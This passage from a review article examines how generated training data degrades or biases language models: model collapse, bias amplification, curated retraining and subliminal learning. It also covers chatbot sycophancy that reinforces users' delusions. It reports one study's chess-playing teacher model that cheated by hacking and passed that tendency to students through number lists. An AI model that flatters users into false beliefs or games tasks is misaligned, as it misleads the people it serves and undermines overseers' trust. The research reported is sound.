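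The metaphor experiment supports writing down one's own idea before asking the model for anything, then using the model to refine it. This habit preserves variety, but it may not protect against false beliefs, because refinement can also make a mistaken theory more convincing.

There is some theoretical support for consulting outside sources. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a lying bot with π = 0.5 confirms the false claim in 70% of its replies to a user who is already convinced of it. An impartial source would confirm it 40% of the time, so she would need two outside reports for every reply to stop her confidence from growing. If the bot selects only from true evidence, one outside report for every five replies is enough. These ratios depend on the model's arbitrary settings, but they suggest that one sceptical friend can't easily counteract hours of daily agreement.

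Knowing about sycophancy is not always enough to protect a user from it. Chandra and colleagues mention two well-known cases, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, in which the user suspected that the chatbot was flattering him and continued to spiral anyway. A Loom user could also keep a tally of the rejected branches that contradicted her theory, or ask a colleague to read the whole tree and not just the path she kept. Both take little effort, but nobody has tested them, or the most obvious response to Flipnash's warning, which is to set a fixed time to stop for the night.

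Moore and colleagues recommend that general chatbots not express love for users or claim to be sentient. The correlations they found make this reasonable but don't prove that it would prevent spirals. Moore and colleagues also suggest that crisis workers could join a flagged chat directly, since many of the 19 people went through repeated crises and a phone number may not have been enough. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes clinical, design and regulatory measures based on a mechanism it calls provisional.

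Developers can at least compare how models respond to the same user. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man whose ideas become psychotic over a month, and sent one a day to each of 15 models. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day instead of answering. Every model received the same messages, so differences between the replies come from the models. But the man's next message is the same whatever the model replies, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have helped him.

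Training on user approval is unlikely to solve the problem, given how users rated the conversations in Anthropic's study. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies in RLHF, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing the highest-scoring reply from as many as 32 did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

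*The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients who already have delusions tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. A doctor who reads the transcript can see which beliefs the chatbot has been confirming.

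## Training on model output and the loss of rare cases

Model collapse comes from training on generated text, whereas the loops in the earlier sections did not change the model's weights. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and does not rule out an increase in variety when a model with fixed weights keeps rewriting its own sentences.

### How a rare event disappears

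Take a large collection of recipes in which 1% use saffron. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 new recipes. The chance that none of them uses saffron is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A second model that learns only by counting ingredients in those 100 recipes then loses saffron for good, just as the word "that" was lost in the first section's example.

Even if saffron survives the first round, its share has probably changed, and it may now appear in two or three recipes. If each model learns only from the latest 100 recipes, the share changes at random until it reaches either zero or 100%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that an event with an original probability of q eventually vanishes with probability 1 − q. Saffron started at 1%, so 99% of such series end without it, and 1% end with it in every recipe.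 Averaged over many series, the share stays at 1% throughout, so chance alone causes the loss, with no bias against saffron.

In a larger sample of 1,000 recipes, the chance of missing saffron is only about one in 23,000. But the rarest dishes in a larger collection can still easily be lost. If a dish appears once among n recipes, each new recipe has a 1/n chance of being that dish. The chance that it is missing from the next n recipes is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% whether n is a hundred or a trillion. For a dish that appears five times, the chance is about 0.7%.

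### How a bell curve narrows

Most models fit a smooth pattern to their data instead of counting. The simplest example is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which is defined by just its mean and variance. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A model fits a curve to n of these heights and generates n new ones, the next model fits a curve to those, and so on.

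The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This comes out slightly too small, because a sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected shortfall is a factor of 1 − 1/n, so after t generations the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance

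For n = 100 and t = 100 this is 37%, as it was for saffron, because the arithmetic is the same. The standard deviation is then about 6 cm. If the mean hasn't moved, the share of people shorter than 150 cm or taller than 190 cm falls from one in 22 to about one in 1,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shortfall and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Both can be true because a few series get much wider while most get narrower. With n = 100, a typical series loses about 64% of its variance over 100 generations, even with the correction.

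The mean drifts too. With the correction, it is typically about 10 cm from where it started after 100 generations, and the expected squared distance keeps growing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that this drift makes the distance from the original distribution grow without limit in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, while the lost tails contribute only a finite amount.

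This process is slow when samples are large. With a million heights per generation, the expected variance under maximum likelihood takes about 693,000 generations to halve. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for several simple distributions.

### Limited models and imperfect training

Saffron vanished because of sampling error, which Shumailov and colleagues consider the main cause of collapse. Sampling error disappears as the sample size goes to infinity, but other errors can remain.

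A model may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of both toddlers and adults peaks between the two groups, where there are few people. With unlimited samples and perfect training, this error would occur only once, because the next model would learn from data that already follow a single bell curve. A more flexible model may do better or worse, because it avoids this error but can also fit random noise in the previous sample more closely.

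Training can add errors when the procedure favours certain solutions over better ones, even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the data perfectly. In practice the three errors occur together, and each generation passes its errors on to the next.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it the training text in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 tokens after each, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the series for nine generations after the original. They repeated the series five times.

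The researchers measured each model's *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data and trained for ten passes instead of five, and performance fell only slightly.

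Later models produced more passages to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the original model continued with somewhat garbled text about Gothic Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers penalised repetition, the models did even worse.

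The setup probably speeds up the loss of rare cases. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and drops the rest. This removes unlikely wording before sampling error can have any effect, so the result is weaker evidence about text sampled at temperature 1. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the run without original data discarded every real article after the first round, which no developer would do.

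### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues changed that last condition. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one series the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to all the earlier ones.

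When newly generated stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation. An eighth-generation model wrote "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Because the accumulated collection was also larger, the researchers trained a third series of models on purely generated collections that grew at the same rate. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra volume doesn't explain the whole benefit.

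The heights show why keeping old data helps so much. Let e₁ be the first model's random error in estimating the mean. It generates new heights around its own slightly wrong mean, and those heights have a further random error e₂. A second model that sees only the new heights is off by e₁ + e₂. If it averages the old and new heights together, it is off by e₁ + e₂/2, because the new data make up only half of the total. The third model adds e₃/3, the fourth e₄/4, and so on. Squaring these gives an expected squared error proportional to

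1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. With n data points per generation and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error after t generations is

replacing: σ²d / (n − d − 1) × t

accumulating: σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²)

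The table compares these with purely generated datasets that grow each time. The first generation's error counts as 1.

| Generation | Replaced | Generated only, growing | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The 2 in the first row is an older finding, cited in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data.

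Accumulation also protects rare events that were in the original data. If the saffron recipe stays in the collection, a model that learns by counting can never give saffron a probability of zero. But a recipe missing from the original collection remains missing. The collection may also grow so large that a developer can train on only part of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the average error seems to stabilise in this case, though nobody had proved it when they wrote.

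A bounded average error can also hide losses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces. The error rose much more slowly with accumulation than with replacement, and later generations still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce details like glasses and accessories.

### When 1% is too much

In apparent contrast, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops improving the model.

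Heights again give the simplest version. A share p of the data comes from a faulty source whose mean is wrong by δ, and the rest is real. With unlimited data, random errors cancel out, but the estimate is still off by pδ. The squared error therefore cannot fall below

p² × δ²

Dohmatob and colleagues derive the corresponding result for linear regression. Giving less weight to the synthetic data lowers the floor on error, but the floor reaches zero only when practically all of that data is removed. In their simplified networks, poor synthetic data can harm performance more as models get larger, up to a certain size, and less beyond it.

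Squaring the share of synthetic data makes the result much less alarming. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. With 24%, it is about 6% of that error. A developer would notice the floor only after every other source of error had become comparably small. The paper's introduction warns that even small quantities of synthetic data can lead to gibberish, but the theorem does not show this.

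The two results are compatible because they concern different limits. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the amount of data per generation and let the number of generations grow, while Dohmatob and colleagues consider a single round of training and let the amount of data grow. The accumulation proof also assumes that each model's flaws are random and shrink as it gets more data, whereas the strong collapse proof assumes that the flaw in synthetic data, δ, stays the same size however much data there is.

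There is disagreement about which assumption fits the web, and evidence can help settle it. Better models should make fewer random mistakes, but tendencies that many models share won't average out. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found one such tendency, a more positive tone. Pages that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted scored 0.70 on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other pages. A persistent difference in tone behaves much more like δ than like random noise.

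### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the dispute is only about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error on real data, while others require a catastrophic increase, or one that continues without limit. Other definitions concern shrinking variety, blurred or missing categories, lost rare cases, invented content, or a change in how much a model gains from more data.

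As a result, researchers have read the same graph in opposite ways. In one experiment, the error of a face-image generator trained on a mixture of real and generated pictures doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment described the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

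Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a realistic study should let real and synthetic data accumulate, with more data and better filters each time. Under those conditions, they expect that average error won't rise catastrophically or without limit, but that some rare cases will be lost. They don't know how many or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent support for that view.

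They also calculate how long total collapse would take if models learned by counting. The number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original distribution, which would mean trillions of generations for web-scale data. Total collapse is therefore a distant concern, but rare cases can disappear much sooner. In the same counting model, an item that appears only once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation.

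Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. Schaeffer and colleagues cite proofs that the average error can stay bounded even as the human share of an accumulating dataset approaches zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are insufficient and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Researchers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether old data stay in the collection, and partly because they accept different amounts of error.

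### How much of the web machines have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data, and corrected for errors made by their AI-text detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

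The estimate varied widely between types of site. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English, and about 30% for .com addresses but only 6% for .edu and .gov. It ranged from 11.6% for the best-connected sites to 27.5% for those that few important sites link to. A developer who favours well-connected and institutional sites will therefore collect less machine-written text than the average suggests. But the poorly connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and small sites like these may be the only ones to mention a local fact.

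Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay from the Pew Research Center, found a much lower figure, with only 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026 showing significant signs of AI authorship. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector, but Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of all captures. If people had written every excluded page, Visokay and colleagues' English figure would still be about 19%. Their correction for text that the detector missed may explain some of the remaining gap. The difference in input may also explain some of it, since Visokay and colleagues ran the detector on the extracted main text, while Pew ran it on the page's full text, where menus and notices can dilute the signs.

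The AI share is higher among new pages, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues put it at roughly 35% of newly published English websites by mid-2025. Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though it notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random sample. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite found that about half of new English articles and listicles were mainly AI-generated, a share that had barely changed since early 2025.

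If the AI-written share of new pages stayed constant, the share of all pages would rise as old ones dropped out, but the rise should slow. Visokay and colleagues found that it accelerated, which suggests growth in other kinds of pages or in AI editing of older ones. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the web is far from the 90% AI-generated content that a 2022 Europol report predicted by 2026.

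### Whether deployed models show collapse

Models became much more capable while the machine-written share of the web rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. The agents that beat human proposals on alignment benchmarks in 2026 could not have been built in 2022. This is good evidence against a rapid general decline, but developers changed so much else in those years that we can't isolate the effect of the machine-written text.

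Ordinary benchmarks are also poor at detecting the loss of rare cases. If 1% of a test's questions concern obscure facts and a new model has lost all of those facts, its score falls by at most one percentage point, which a small improvement on the other 99% would hide.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for effects of machine-written text on the web. In months with more of it, pages were more alike in meaning, and AI pages resembled one another 33% more than other pages did. The researchers found no significant drop in factual accuracy or in variety of writing style, although with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a small one. They conclude that future models will learn from less varied text. They leave open whether collapse happens only when a model trains on its own output or also when many different models contribute.

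A cleaner test would train two models with the same recipe, one on an archive from before 2022 and one on an equally large archive from 2026. Researchers could ask both models about facts that appear in both archives, sorted by how many pages mention them. If generated text is crowding out rare knowledge, the second model should do worse than the first mainly on the facts with the fewest mentions.

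### Why developers generate training data anyway

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives growing demand for training data as one reason developers train models on model output. Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 15 trillion over three versions, and the supply of public text is finite.

Generated text can also be more useful than unselected web text. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the 470 million tokens of TinyStories in language that a young child could follow, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn from it to write coherent, simple English. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories as the "real" data in their experiment, so their results show how far later models moved from machine-written stories, not how much human writing was lost.

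A developer can ask a model for whatever the existing data lack, such as worked solutions to an unusual kind of problem, which isn't possible with uncontrolled web text. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing and eventually negative returns. It also cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile, and that small models trained on a larger model's output often fail on rare knowledge.

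### Filtering out machine-written text

A filter can reduce the problem if it recognises most machine-written pages. If 24% of pages are machine-written, as estimated, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly removes 1% of human pages would leave a collection that is about 3% machine-written. In the calculation with heights, this lowers the error floor by a factor of about 60, if the pages the filter misses are no worse than the ones it catches.

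Detectors are much less reliable on some kinds of text. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, one of the detectors they tested, caught only 15% of machine-written text on a non-English benchmark. At that rate, filtering the non-English web would reduce the machine-written share only from 17% to about 15%. Detectors can also mistake an unusual human style for a machine's, and the filter then removes rare examples that the collection can't easily replace.

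Developers also need to know when a collection has become risky to train on. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies describe how collapse happens but not how to judge an unlabelled collection. The paper looks for changes in the tail of the distribution, because rare items can disappear while averages remain normal.

### Checking generated answers

Verification keeps generated text only if it passes a test of quality. For a program, the test might be whether it gives the right output. If a model solves half of its problems, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, then 95% of the accepted answers are correct. The next model can therefore learn from data that are better, on average, than the first model's unfiltered output.

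The checker must be stricter when correct answers are rare. If the model solves a hard problem only 1% of the time, the same checker accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one. With a perfect checker, the developer could recover the rare solution by generating more answers. The chance of at least one correct answer is 63% in 100 attempts and over 99% in 500. This is the saffron calculation in reverse, except that someone has to know which rare thing to look for.

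Verification can itself make data less varied. If a model answers an easy problem correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each yield about 90 correct answers to the easy problem and one to the hard one. A developer who keeps every answer that passes will train the next model almost entirely on easy problems. Keeping an equal number of correct answers for each problem avoids this, but takes more computing.

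Repeating the process can't remove errors that the checker doesn't detect. If 50% of answers are correct, 40% have errors that the tests catch and 10% have errors that they miss, then after one round 83% of the accepted answers are correct and 17% contain errors. Further rounds with the same tests don't change these shares. For essays or advice there is often no test, and developers rely on people's preferences, which have biases too. Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet rigorously studied how well curation and filtering prevent collapse.

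### Adding fresh human text

New human data limit the drift even if developers discard all old data. Let r be the share of fresh human data in each generation, and let v be the squared error that a model would have if all its data were real. In the example with heights, each generation keeps a fraction 1 − r of the previous model's error and adds new random error. In the long run the expected squared error of the mean settles at

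v / (1 − (1 − r)²)

The error is about 5 times v with 10% fresh data and about 50 times v with 1%. Without any fresh data, it grows without limit. A small, fixed share of fresh data is therefore enough to stop this growth but may leave the model much worse than one trained on real data, which helps explain why researchers disagree about whether small shares work. If 76% of the data is human, as the estimate for the web would suggest, the error is only 6% above v. This assumes that machine-written text has no persistent bias.

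Fresh data can also bring back what an earlier model lost. If 10 of every 100 recipes come from people, each generation has about a 10% chance of including a new saffron recipe. Saffron may still disappear from time to time, but it will return after about ten generations on average.

Shumailov and colleagues expect developers who have text from before language models became widespread to have an advantage, and propose that companies share information about which text their models produced. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that leading laboratories already have large collections of older text. Those collections preserve old knowledge, but an archive from 2022 can't describe a law passed in 2025. To cover recent events, developers need new text written by people and a way to identify it. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof of human authorship, because detecting model-written text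 may become less reliable as models improve.

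## Biases, traits and preferences passed on through generated training data

Generated training data can change a model even if no rare cases go missing. In the recipe example, chance alone removed saffron, and its average share over many series stayed at 1%. If each model mentions saffron slightly too often, or if people mostly share the saffron recipes, that average rises, even if the recipes stay as varied as before in every other respect.

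### Tags that return as training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of an online collection of photos of women in hospital uniform, where nothing in the photos shows who is a doctor. People have tagged two thirds of the photos "nurse". A model that maximizes accuracy will tag every new photo "nurse". If users post as many automatically tagged photos as the collection already holds, the share of "nurse" tags rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its tags from the learned probabilities leaves the share at 67%, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first model.

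In the general version, people add m new examples each round and the latest model adds k. Developers then train a new model on everything collected so far. "Bias" here means any measured average, such as the share of "nurse" tags, and δ is the largest gap between a model's bias and the bias of its training data. Suppose the collection settles at a bias of x above the human level. New examples must then average x as well. The human ones contribute nothing and the model's are at most x + δ above the human level, so at worst

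x = k / (m + k) × (x + δ)

This gives x = kδ/m. The model's own bias, x + δ, is then

(m + k) / m × δ

The bias can reach twice the initial gap if models produce half of the new examples, and five times the gap if they produce 80%. Taori and Hashimoto prove that this limit holds in every round, provided δ doesn't grow as the collection does. A model that samples accurately has a small δ. Some classifiers that always give their top answer also have a small δ, because a network that fits its training labels exactly tends to reproduce the labels' proportions on hard cases.

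Their first experiment used pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points over the same period, because the collection had grown tenfold. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

The second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking. For activities associated mainly with women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. Because of this 20-point gap, the formula sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the models predicted women 95% of the time when they had labelled half of the new photos, and 97% when they had labelled 80%. For activities associated mainly with men, the predictions moved towards men.

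In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences and wrote 80% of the new text. With nucleus sampling, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5%. With beam search, it fell to 11.5%, further from the 23% in the human text. Few people would object to less toxicity, but beam search also raised the average number of quotation marks per completion from 2.5 to 5.7, a sign of repetitive text. This increase exceeded the theoretical limit, but beam search doesn't meet the conditions for that limit. When the researchers deliberately overfitted the model to its training text, the final average was only 0.8 quotation marks, but the completions were less coherent and contained more memorised text.

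### People keep what they like

Taori and Hashimoto assume that every output is added to the training data, but people usually post the outputs they like. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the dataset JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers retrain models on outputs chosen this way.

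Suppose a model writes two kinds of text equally often, plain and dramatic, and people see them in random pairs. When a pair contains one of each, they choose the dramatic text 60% of the time. The next model learns from the winners. If p is the current share of dramatic text, both texts in a pair are dramatic with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The new share is therefore

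p′ = p² + 1.2p(1 − p)

Plain text's share falls from 50% to 45% in the first round, then to 40%, 35%, 31% and 26%. After 20 rounds it is about 1%. This happens even though nobody wanted to eliminate plain text and people preferred it in 40% of the mixed pairs.

The formula can also be written as p′ = p + 0.2p(1 − p), so the shift is largest when the two kinds are equally common and shrinks as one of them disappears. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version, in which a measure of how much people like the outputs rises by an amount at least proportional to its variance. Under their assumptions, only the best-liked outputs eventually remain, and they keep their original proportions relative to one another. If people don't care whether a dramatic story is set in Lisbon or Oslo, both settings survive.

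Choosing from more options speeds this up. With very many options and the same relative preference, the odds of dramatic text grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, and its probability reaches 88% after five. In that limit, t rounds have exactly the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight β of 1/t. Web users who post their favourite outputs can therefore train later models on their preferences without anyone designing a reward.

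Fresh human text limits the shift. If half of that text is always dramatic and half plain, the share of dramatic text settles at these levels:

| Fresh human text in each round | Long-run share of dramatic text |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |

Even when a large share of the training data is human-written, some bias remains, because people choose among the model's outputs in every round. Keeping old data protects against random errors, as the last section described, but a steady preference doesn't average out.

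Ferbach and colleagues tested this with small pictures in ten classes, using an image classifier to make the choices. When it favoured pictures that looked like planes, retraining produced almost nothing but planes within ten rounds. In another run, it favoured pictures it could classify confidently, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When the training data included two real pictures for every chosen one, the classes stayed roughly equal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a small amount of real data was not enough protection when somebody chose the generated pictures in order to do damage.

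### Fine-tuning on a writer's choices

Kees and Janus propose fine-tuning models on cyborgist sessions, which is a form of curated retraining where often only one person does the choosing. In the section on Loom, a writer choosing from five options raised the share of paragraphs that mention who reads the system's logs from 10% to 41%. If a fine-tuned model reproduces that share and she chooses the same way again, the remark will appear in 93% of the paragraphs in her next session.

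After fine-tuning on the second session as well, the model would include the remark in 93% of its paragraphs, and all five paragraphs in a batch would contain it 69% of the time. In those batches, the writer couldn't choose a paragraph without it, even if she had grown tired of the subject. If half of the training text in each round were unselected output from the original model, the share would settle at about 54%.

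A shared model would probably change differently. Writers' opposing tastes partly cancel out, leaving mostly the preferences they have in common, so the blind spots they share are the greater danger. In an earlier example, a writer's choices raised the share of continuations with an invisible but persuasive error from 20% to 67%. If a model fine-tuned on such text produces the error 67% of the time, more than 99% of the continuations she keeps in her next session will contain it.

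Training on all of Loom's saved branches equally would remove much of this effect, but it would also remove most of what the model could learn from her choices. Developers could instead use the rejected branches to check how far each session has moved a trait before deciding whether to train on it. A sudden rise in remarks about logs would be easy to count, but only someone who can recognise the invisible error could count it.

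### A preference carried by numbers

In those examples, the trait is visible in the training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the trait wasn't visible, and called the effect *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a student model, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names owls.

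In Feng and colleagues' own version, a student model named cats 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Another student, trained on the same lists with different settings, named cats 3% of the time. Researchers have disagreed about what this means.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. A simplified version starts with a small change d in the teacher's weights. This changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts from the teacher's old weights, and training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first step is then a small positive number η times JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To measure the overlap between this step and the teacher's change, multiply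 the two weight by weight and add up the products:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change was a training step towards liking owls, imitating the teacher's numbers either moves the student towards liking owls or has no effect on that preference. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

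The theorem covers only one small training step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the overlap lasts over many steps. Their network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three more with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. This is possible because all the outputs depend on the same inner layers.

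The overlap was tiny but positive at 78% of training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well. Slowing the student's departure from its starting point early in training had worked as a remedy in small language models, but here it lowered accuracy only to 49%.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt shifts the network's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a weight change that produces the same shift. How strongly this direction affects a model's answers helps predict which animal preferences transfer.

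### Whether the effect is an artefact

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. The researchers found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

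Feng and colleagues traced the pattern at low ranks to an unsuitable learning rate (the size of each training step). With a suitable rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, also transferred it strongly once the student had 500,000 lists. Repeating a small set of lists many times didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. Developers who train on large synthetic datasets therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent this transfer.

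Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, and the later work doesn't overturn this. One student model named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the system prompt from its training, but only 13% with an empty one, against a base rate of 9%.

Most of these experiments used simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number lists, students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. Another teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

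For both results, Dubiński and colleagues trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain more information than the sampled numbers. The French rule also transferred through sampled numbers, but only weakly, and it took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The researchers say their results prove that such transfer can happen, but don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training.

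### Models with different origins

Subliminal transfer is usually much weaker between models with different starting weights. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher model was trained to count letters. Training a student from the same base model only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to as much as 60%. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, practically the same as a control.

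Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, still found small effects when the teacher and student had different starting weights. In their number experiments with one family of small models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points among them.

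To find what carries the preference, they also replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher started a list with each number. In the small Pythia models, these lists retained 40–92% of the effect. In OLMo, a different model family, they retained 5–36%. So part of the signal can be simply the teacher's tendency to start lists with certain numbers.

In a second set of experiments, the students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. The text didn't mention the animals, but the probabilities included their names, and removing those names sharply reduced the transfer. Developers increasingly train models this way, and a filter that checks only the text would miss the signal.

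Readable text can also pass a preference from one model to an unrelated one. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to mention that preference. The preference still transfers across model families, but later work found subtle traces of it in the answers, which people and language models could often identify. This is ordinary learning from content that the filter missed, so explaining it doesn't require the shared starting weights in Cloud and colleagues' theorem.

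### A model's judgements about itself

Developers also have models judge their own answers. The forum essay *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* describes several methods. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites replies, or chooses the better of two, and the results become training data. In another method, a model answers a question many times, and developers train it on the answer it gives most often.

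The essay argues that such training can amplify the model's existing flaws. For example, suppose that every question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. In a majority vote over 25 attempts, that answer wins about 85% of the time. If the next model learns to answer in those proportions, it gives that answer about 85% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

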